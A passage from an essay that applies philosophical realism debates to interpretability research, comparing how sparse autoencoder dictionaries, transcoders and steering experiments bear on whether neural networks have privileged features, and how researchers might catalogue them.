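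*Weights Read and Write Features* (2026) shows that the continuity is partly formal. Each transcoder feature, like each component in parameter decomposition, has a direction it reads and a direction it writes, and the paper shows how to rewrite a transcoder as a kind of parameter decomposition. Both methods use such pairs from the outset, so the pairs survive the change of method because of how the methods are built.

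Attention heads offer a better candidate for retained structure. Researchers have long described certain heads as "previous token heads", because they mostly attend to the token just before the current one. The model that Bushnaq and colleagues studied has such a head, but VPD attributed the behaviour to one pair of subcomponents spread over several heads, though it could have divided it among many unrelated subcomponents. Removing one of the pair greatly reduced attention to recent tokens in all the heads that had strongly attended to them. The description of the behaviour predates VPD, but the unit that explains it is now the pair of subcomponents instead of the head.

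However, anyone can see where a head attends by printing its attention pattern. The surviving result was an observed regularity, which Worrall would count as empirical content and expect any adequate successor theory to keep.

It is also too early to call VPD a successor. The decomposed model, using only the subcomponents VPD marks as necessary, predicts text about as well as the original did after 8% to 12% of its training. A longer adversarial search can still find supposedly unnecessary subcomponents whose removal ruins the output. Bushnaq and colleagues themselves remark that one would first have to accept that "ground truth" mechanisms exist in non-toy networks.

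### The return of the neuron

Worrall's argument also requires that discarded entities stay discarded, but neurons have returned. Many researchers had turned from neurons to learned features because single neurons often respond to several unrelated things. Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026), in *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, examined 13 transcoders and found that many of their features closely match a single neuron in both the direction they read and the direction they write. In the late layers of the Gemma 3 models, these features made up 6% to 37% of the dictionary, depending on the model's size, but 58% to 83% of all feature activations. They are also the features most likely to reappear when researchers retrain the transcoder.

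Shabalin and Piotrowski also replaced MLP blocks with their most active neurons, corrected by a single trained linear map. This reconstructed the blocks' outputs much less accurately than transcoders did, but preserved the model's predictions better. Less accurate geometry therefore went with better predictions, which is a problem for anyone who hopes to explain the success of interpretability by the geometry its methods preserve. Transcoders did better on another test, where they had features for many specific two-word phrases that no single neuron picked out.

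A structural realist can reply that a neuron's identity comes from its connections, so returning to neurons also means returning to relations. That may be true, but the reply gives up Worrall's argument, which relied on relations surviving when entities do not.

### Hindsight and a short record

Kyle Stanford objects that realists such as Psillos identify the essential parts of an old theory only after seeing which parts survived. Research on networks trained to do modular arithmetic shows how easily this can happen. Earlier studies concluded that networks trained on modular multiplication use nearly all frequencies, which suggested that their method was less interpretable than the one used for addition. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) finds that this result was an artefact of arranging the numbers in their usual order. For multiplication modulo 7, the useful order is 1, 3, 2, 6, 4, 5, in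 which each number is 3 times the one before, modulo 7. If the numbers are placed round a circle in this order, multiplying by 2 always means moving two places, and only a few frequencies are needed.

If researchers can reorder the inputs however they like, they can find circles in many places. In this case the order follows from the rules of multiplication, so they could have predicted it before looking at the network. Some predictions of this kind fail. McCracken and colleagues describe an earlier proposal that networks use the same general method for modular addition and for combining permutations. This was a structural claim made in advance, but a later study of networks trained on permutations found a different method.

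Interpretability has one advantage over the history of science. Philip Kitcher wrote that no sensible realist would hold that a theory's success justifies its idle parts, but historians have to judge which parts were idle. Interpretability researchers can remove part of a network's representation and measure the effect, as Kantamneni and Tegmark did with the helix, so they can identify which relations the network uses before a new method is introduced.

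So far, researchers have mostly used new interpretability methods alongside the old ones. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* attributes the different uses of "feature" to real disagreement about the right level of analysis, and Goodfire promotes manifolds but still calls SAEs valuable tools. The pessimistic half of Worrall's argument is therefore weak too. If researchers have not abandoned probe directions or dictionary entries, the history of interpretability gives us little reason to expect that they will.

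The record is also short. Fresnel's equations have lasted about two centuries, while the work on numbers from modular addition to *Convergent Evolution* took little more than three years. There is also no count of how many proposed relations have failed, so we can't judge how impressive the ones that have survived are. Researchers could start such a record now, for example by predicting that the parts of a model's weights that read numbers will respond more similarly to 3 and 13 than to 3 and 8, and then decomposing those weights to check.

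## What each view implies for cataloguing features

Researchers who train an SAE often publish a catalogue that gives each dictionary direction a number and a short label written by a language model. Realists and structural realists could all use the same catalogue, but they would interpret it differently and disagree about what could be wrong with it.

### Twenty-three entries on one curve

Goodfire found a curve in a language model's activations along which words are arranged by how closely they rhyme with "-ore". Perfect rhymes such as "door" are at one end, near-rhymes such as "car" are further along, and poor rhymes such as "wire" are at the other end. An SAE uses 23 dictionary entries to reconstruct this curve. Five of them are listed here, with their automatic labels shortened:

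| Entry | Label |
| --- | --- |
| 2478 | Words beginning with "Hor" |
| 4596 | The token "Horde", especially in games and fantasy |
| 7471 | Names for the parties in legal opinions, such as "Petitioner" |
| 10637 | The word "Corporate" in titles and names of organisations |
| 23118 | Triangles and their sides |

None of the 23 labels mentions rhyme. Goodfire concludes that the SAE has broken the curve into pieces that look unrelated and obscure its overall meaning. This is slightly overstated, because 17 of the labels describe words or fragments spelled with "or", and an attentive reader might guess that they belong together. But nobody could tell from the labels that the words run in order from "door" to "wire", or why legal parties and triangles are on the list.

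The rhyme label is also an interpretation. Goodfire's evidence is that the curve contains words that sound alike, including some with different spellings, such as "fire" and "higher". Goodfire does not report testing whether moving an activation along the curve changes which rhymes the model produces.

### Four versions of one entry

Ronge, Maier and Eberhardt (2026), in *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins*, adopt a two-part test for whether part of a model represents a concept. It must activate on instances of the concept, and manipulating it must change the concept's role in the output. Realists and structural realists could all use this test, but they would write different entries for a direction that passed it. If entry 4596 did, they might write:

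| Position | Entry for direction 4596 |
| --- | --- |
| Realism about individual features | The model has a "Horde" feature, and this is its direction. |
| Epistemic view | This direction is active on "Horde". With 22 others, it reconstructs a curve from "door" to "wire". We do not know whether the model uses it as a unit. |
| Moderate ontic view | The model has a feature that consists entirely in its relations: the inputs that activate it, its neighbours on the rhyme curve and its effects on later layers. |
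| Eliminative ontic view | (No separate entry.) The activations for these words run in order from "door" to "wire". Direction 4596 is one of 23 that we can use to describe them. |

The moderate entry needs positions on the curve and effects on later layers, which the published list doesn't give, so someone would have to measure them first. A realist might also decide that the curve is the model's real unit and replace all 23 entries with one for rhyme.

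The positions also have different standards for a good catalogue:

| Position | Two entries are duplicates if | An entry is false if | A complete catalogue would contain |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Realism about individual features | They give the same direction | The model does not use that direction, or uses it for something else | Every feature the model has |
| Epistemic view | No available test can tell them apart | One of the relations in it does not hold | Every relation we can measure, but perhaps not the model's own features |
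| Moderate ontic view | They have all the same relations | One of the relations does not hold, or the relations do not pick out a single feature | Every feature's place among the others |
| Eliminative ontic view | They summarise the same relations | Those relations do not hold | Every relation, since there are no features to list |

Suppose a second SAE reconstructs the rhyme curve equally well with 19 directions, none of which is on the first SAE's list. A realist about directions will think that at most one of the two lists is right. Someone who holds the epistemic view will keep both and admit that we can't choose between them. On the moderate view, if no relation in the network favours either list, the curve may be a feature but the directions are not. An eliminativist will regard the two lists as duplicates.

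Even within a single dictionary, it can be unclear how many features to count. Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello (2026) note in *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* that SAEs often learn both a direction and its near-opposite, because their coefficients cannot be negative. These are two entries in the catalogue if a feature is a direction, but one if a feature is a whole axis.

Entries can also be false in ways that are easy to miss. Barez and colleagues describe feature absorption, in which a general entry fails to activate on some inputs because a more specific one activates instead. A feature for words that start with "S" might not activate on "short" if the dictionary has a separate "short" feature. Similarly, entry 2478, for words beginning with "Hor", might be inactive on "Horde" because entry 4596 is active instead. Its label would then be false, but adding "unless 4596 is active"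 would correct it. Because this correction relates two entries, even a realist has a reason to record such relations.

### Agreement between random seeds

If a network has one correct list of features, SAEs trained on the same activations should find roughly the same list. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, tested this by training SAEs that differed only in the random seed, which sets the starting weights. They matched the entries of two dictionaries one-to-one to maximize average similarity, once using the encoder weights and once using the dictionary directions. They counted an entry as shared if both matchings gave it the same partner with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7.

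In an SAE with 131,000 entries trained on Llama 3 8B, only 30% of entries were shared. In one with about 33,000 entries trained on the much smaller Pythia 160M, 42% were shared. Paulo and Belrose then compared nine SAEs trained on the smaller model and found that about 35% of entries appeared in only one of them. The matching threshold, a cosine of 0.7, allows directions to be about 45 degrees apart, so the low figures don't result from requiring near-identical directions.

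Some unshared entries had good labels. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its label predicted its activity well. The entry matched to it in the other dictionary had a cosine similarity of only 0.10 and responded to characters inside longer words. A realist has to say either that the second SAE missed a real feature or that the first SAE found one that isn't real, and a convincing label doesn't show which is true.

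A larger comparison had more favourable results. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 SAEs, each with 16,384 entries, on one layer of GPT-2. They compared only the dictionary directions, again with a threshold of 0.7. About 52% of entries were stable, meaning they reappeared in at least 95% of the other runs. About 10% were unstable, reappearing in at most 5%.

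The unstable entries were also less important. Gerasimov and colleagues compared removing stable entries with removing four times as many unstable ones, a ratio chosen because unstable entries are rarely active. Removing the stable entries did much more damage to both the reconstruction and the model's predictions. The word "substring" appeared in 39% of the explanations for unstable entries, but in only 11% of those for stable ones. Many of the labels on the rhyme curve describe fragments such as "Dor" and "Por", so some of those entries might well fail to reappear. Goodfire does not report testing this.

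### Canonical units

In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) call a set of units canonical if it is unique, complete and atomic (no unit breaks down into simpler ones). This is close to what a realist wants from a catalogue. Differences between seeds already count against uniqueness, and Leask and colleagues tested the other two conditions.

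One test of completeness moves entries from larger dictionaries into smaller ones. In a GPT-2 dictionary with 1,536 entries, 657 were not close to any entry in a dictionary with 768. Adding such entries to the smaller dictionary tended to improve its reconstructions, so it had been missing information. One of the new entries responded to the phrase "make sure".

To test whether dictionary entries are atomic, researchers trained one SAE on the directions in another's dictionary. It broke an "Einstein" entry down into directions for science, famous people, Germany and words starting with a capital E, among others. Given only the labels of the parts, a language model picked the correct entry from five options 73% of the time.

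Sparsity could explain why larger dictionaries contain compound features, such as one for blue squares. A dictionary with separate entries for three colours and three shapes needs six entries, and a blue square activates two of them. A dictionary with nine entries can have one for each combination, so a blue square activates only one. This makes the description sparser, even if the network represents colour and shape separately.

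The test of atomicity is less decisive than the test of completeness. The second SAE accounted for only 55% of the variation in the directions, and any vector can be written as a sum of others. The "Einstein" result shows that a simpler description is possible, but not that the network builds its representation of Einstein from those parts. Leask and colleagues are unsure whether canonical units exist, and recommend choosing a dictionary size to suit the task.

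### Attempts to improve agreement

Some researchers think better methods could make dictionaries agree. In *Mechanistic Interpretability Should Prioritize Feature Consistency in SAEs* (2025), Song, Muhamed and colleagues paired the entries of different dictionaries and averaged the absolute cosine similarities of the pairs. With SAEs that keep only the k largest coefficients, this average reached 0.80 on language-model activations.

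They also adapt a theorem about when the dictionary is unique apart from the order and scale of its entries. Every input must have an exact reconstruction from at most k entries, no two such combinations may give the same reconstruction, and the data must be varied enough. For a dictionary with m entries, the theorem guarantees uniqueness for a suitable set of

k × C(m, k)²

examples, where C(m, k) is the number of ways to choose k entries from m. In their simulation, with 16 entries and 3 active at once, this comes to 940,800 examples. The SAE matched the true dictionary with a score of 0.97 after seeing only 50,000. For 16,384 entries with 64 active, the number of examples has 363 digits. The theorem therefore can't assure us that real dictionaries are unique, although the simulation suggests that much less data may be enough.

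Jedryszek and Crook (2026), in *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization*, added a penalty on large weights to SAEs for Pythia 70M, a small language model. The share of live entries (those that had not collapsed during training) common to three seeds rose from under 2% to about 35%. But in the SAE they examined most closely, only 1,699 of 16,384 entries were live, so the number of shared entries rose from fewer than 330 to about 600, a much smaller improvement than the percentages suggest.

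Agreement about directions is also not enough. Nelson and colleagues prove that two SAEs can have the same dictionary and reconstruct activations equally well, yet activate different entries for the same input. In the invented layer, suppose the dictionary is (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8), with at most two entries active. Rome can be 4 units of (1, 0) and 3 of (0, 1), or 3.75 units of (0.6, 0.8) and 1.75 of (1, 0). The "city" direction is inactive in one description and strongly active in the other. They also show that this ambiguity nearly disappears under certain conditions, one of which is that the entries an SAE uses together are close to perpendicular.

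In *Beyond SAEs*, Choi, Lim and colleagues (2026) try to improve both kinds of agreement. An ordinary SAE computes its coefficients in a single step, and these are often not the best ones for its dictionary. Choi and colleagues instead search for good coefficients for each input before each dictionary update. On two vision models and two small language models, the average cosine between matched entries was 0.84 and the average correlation between their coefficients was 0.78. The averages for six existing kinds of SAE were about 0.71 and 0.57.

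High agreement does not always mean a better dictionary. On one of the vision models, leaving out the step that discourages duplicates raised the dictionary score from 0.78 to 0.85, but 5,564 of the entries were then duplicates.

Dictionaries of different sizes also still had different entries. A "golden retriever" entry in a small dictionary corresponded to six entries in a larger one, including fur, tails and puppies. Even if a method gave the same result for every seed at each size, a realist would still have to explain which size is right.

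### Why dictionaries disagree

A control experiment by Gerasimov and colleagues provides the most direct evidence against the idea that dictionaries disagree because the network has no privileged features to find. They trained SAEs on a copy of GPT-2 with random weights. The share of stable entries collapsed, although a language model could still write labels that scored well. If SAEs imposed the same features on any activations, they should have agreed on the random network too.

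This shows that training gives a network something that makes dictionaries agree, but it might not be a set of features. Surveyors who follow the same rules will draw the same grid over a landscape, and the shape of the land may affect where the lines fall, but the grid is not part of the landscape. A method that optimizes for sparsity might similarly find the same directions each time because of the relations among a trained network's activations, even if the network doesn't use those directions as units. Stable entries are therefore evidence against the idea that dictionaries are arbitrary, but they are compatible with all four positions.

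Bhalla and colleagues suggest that much of the instability could also arise because SAEs find different but equally good ways to cover the same manifold. For example, an SAE with dictionary entries at 0, 120 and 240 degrees on a circle can reconstruct any point on the circle from at most two of them, without negative coefficients. Another SAE could do equally well with entries at 60, 180 and 300 degrees. The closest entries in the two dictionaries have a cosine similarity of 0.5, so a test with a threshold of 0.7 would find no matches.

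With more entries, however, the same test would miss the difference. If each SAE used nine evenly spaced entries, every entry would be within 20 degrees of one in the other dictionary, a cosine of at least 0.94. Equivalent coverings therefore explain disagreement best when an SAE covers a curve with few entries, or when a manifold takes up many dimensions, so that entries in the two dictionaries can lie farther apart. It is unclear whether either condition holds for the rhyme curve, which has 23 entries.

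Gerasimov and colleagues found some evidence for this kind of explanation. Unstable entries rarely reappeared individually, but the space they spanned in one run closely approximated the space they spanned in another. They also built artificial data in which 20 of 100 known features lay in a single plane. SAEs almost always recovered the other 80, but entries in the plane reappeared only about a quarter of the time. In GPT-2, however, the unstable entries effectively filled 59% to 65% of the available dimensions. This is less than the roughly 80% that stable entries filled, but much more than we would expect from a few simple curves.

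The remaining explanation is that training is imperfect. Paulo and Belrose attribute the differences to the many local optima in SAE training, which are solutions that no small change can improve. Choi and colleagues' results suggest that better training would help. On artificial data with known features, their method recovered the dictionary almost perfectly in all 16 settings they tried, including some where ordinary SAEs failed.

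But more training alone doesn't remove the problem. When Gerasimov and colleagues increased the training data to 10 billion tokens, the share of unstable entries levelled off at about 8%. Choi and colleagues found lower agreement on real activations than on artificial data, and suggest that some concepts may not be single directions.

These explanations can each be true of different entries. Imperfect training probably accounts for a good part of the disagreement between seeds, since a better method reduces it so much. The four positions differ over the rest, and comparing seeds cannot by itself show whether it comes from equivalent coverings or from a lack of privileged features.

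### The argument from manipulation

The strongest case for giving features individual entries comes from what researchers can do with those features. In the 1980s Ian Hacking argued that experimenters have a reason to believe in electrons that does not depend on any particular theory. They can spray electrons or positrons onto a metal ball to change its charge, and use this to look for something else, such as quarks. On this view, called entity realism, we should believe in things we can reliably use as tools, even if our theories about them are wrong. This is almost the reverse of the view held by Worrall, who trusts the equations and not the entities.

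Steering seems to provide similar evidence for features. Ronge and colleagues describe an experiment in which Anthropic's researchers set a "transit infrastructure" feature in Claude 3 Sonnet to five times its maximum activation. When asked for the best way to get to a nearby grocery store, the model answered "Walk across the bridge" instead of "Walk". In another experiment, increasing the activation of a feature for neutrality and impartiality lowered the model's score on a test of social bias. Removing a component can also have a specific effect, as with the subcomponent that Bushnaq and colleagues linked to attention to recent tokens.

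Researchers chose the "transit infrastructure" direction by looking at which inputs activate it, and its label then predicted the effect of using it to change the output. A realist can argue that such results would be a strange coincidence if catalogue entries were only a convenient way to describe many relations.

A structural realist can accept all these results, because nobody denies that the vector exists or that adding it has effects. The vector's effects on later layers are relations, so they belong in a structuralist's catalogue too. Many other vectors may have the same effect on a given output, as they did in the invented layer.

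Most steering experiments also fall short of Hacking's standard. Experimenters used positrons to look for quarks, whereas interpretability researchers often steer with a feature to test whether its own label is correct. Ronge and colleagues quote Anthropic's researchers giving this as their reason for steering. Using a well-understood direction to discover something new about another part of the network would be closer to Hacking's argument.

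Stricter experiments could still support the realist. Barez and colleagues recommend testing three things:

- **Necessity:** whether removing a feature removes the concept from the model's responses.
- **Sufficiency:** whether activating only that feature produces the corresponding behaviour.
- **Specificity:** whether the feature affects that concept and not others.

If a direction passed all three tests and its neighbours did not, it would be hard to argue that the direction was only one of many equally good descriptions.

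### When steering one direction fails

Steering often fails. Jedryszek and Crook steered Pythia 70M with 300 randomly chosen entries from an ordinary SAE, using three prompts for each. A language model judged that the output had moved towards the expected concept in only 6.3% of cases. With the weight penalty, the rate was 13.0%, but this excludes 115 of the 300 entries, which had no valid label. Counting them as failures lowers the rate to 8.0%.

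Ronge and colleagues had mixed results when they tried to reproduce Anthropic's findings with public SAEs for Llama 3.1. They extracted some features and steered the model with them, but the effects depended on the layer, the strength of the intervention and the context. They also had trouble distinguishing features with similar themes.

Failures like these weaken the argument from manipulation for most entries, but they don't refute realism. A feature might be real but mislabelled, or the researcher might have manipulated it at the wrong strength. Jedryszek and Crook used the same strength for every feature, which may explain some of their failures.

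Curvature is another possible cause, and it would help explain why steering strength matters. Bhalla and colleagues point out that steering with one entry can push an activation off a manifold instead of along it. On the weekday circle, adding the Thursday direction, (−0.90, 0.43), to Monday, (1, 0), can't give exactly Thursday at any strength. Adding one unit gives (0.10, 0.43), which is less than halfway from the centre to the circle, in a direction between Tuesday and Wednesday. Adding five units gives a point in roughly the right direction but about four times as far from the centre as the days are.

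In the mountain-car experiment, moving an activation along a curve worked, but moving it in a straight line did not. This shows that such a failure can come from the method rather than the model. The result favours including relations among directions in the catalogue. But if moving along the curve gives reliable control, a follower of Hacking can conclude that the curve is real.

The rhyme curve would be a good place to test this. Researchers could strengthen entry 4596 alone while the model completes a rhyming couplet, and separately move the activation along the curve. If the entry is a "Horde" feature, strengthening it should make the model more likely to mention hordes. If the curve is the unit, moving along it should change which words the model chooses as rhymes, and strengthening the entry alone should have a weaker or less predictable effect. Each intervention could also have a specific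 effect, in which case the catalogue should contain both the entry and the curve. An eliminativist would need to find that neither intervention had a specific effect, or that many unrelated ways of dividing the same space worked equally well.

### Keeping a catalogue

Much of this disagreement makes no difference to how researchers should work. Whichever position they hold, they have good reason to record which inputs activate an entry, which other entries activate with it, the angles between them and the effects of changing them. They should group the 23 rhyme entries, because the labels are misleading when read separately, and test both the group and its members by intervention. They should also report how often each entry reappears with other seeds and dictionary sizes. Eliminativists need these records to describe the relations, while realists need them to find out which entries are real.

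Holders of these views would disagree about what to do when dictionaries conflict. Gerasimov and colleagues pooled entries from several SAEs and built a new dictionary from those that reappeared most often. After some further training, it reconstructed activations almost as well as an ordinary one. A realist can regard the new dictionary as closer to the truth, though a feature could be real and still hard for SAEs to find. Someone who holds the epistemic view will value it as a record of which entries recur across runs, but will not assume that those entries are the model's own units. On the moderate view, the catalogue must still record how the pooled entries relate to each other and to any curve that the unstable entries help to cover. An eliminativist would regard the new dictionary only as easier for researchers to share.

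Another option is to change the network. Barez and colleagues describe work that fine-tunes a language model together with an SAE while keeping the dictionary's directions close to perpendicular, which makes the features easier to identify. A realist should not assume that the original model had these features, since the fine-tuning may have created them. But an eliminativist about today's networks could accept that such a model has privileged features, because the ontic thesis might be true of some networks and false of others.

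In practice, the views differ most on what a missing entry means. Paulo and Belrose note that some researchers hope to list all of a model's features and use the list to check, for example, that the model will never lie. On the realist view this is possible in principle, but a dictionary with no entry for lying would prove little at present, because training with another seed might produce one. On the epistemic view, even a dictionary that came out the same with every seed could leave out the model's own feature for lying. On the moderate view, checking the entries one at a time would not be enough, because what a feature does depends on its relations to the others. An eliminativist would test whether any combination of activations that the model can reach leads it to lie, rather than look for a lying feature.
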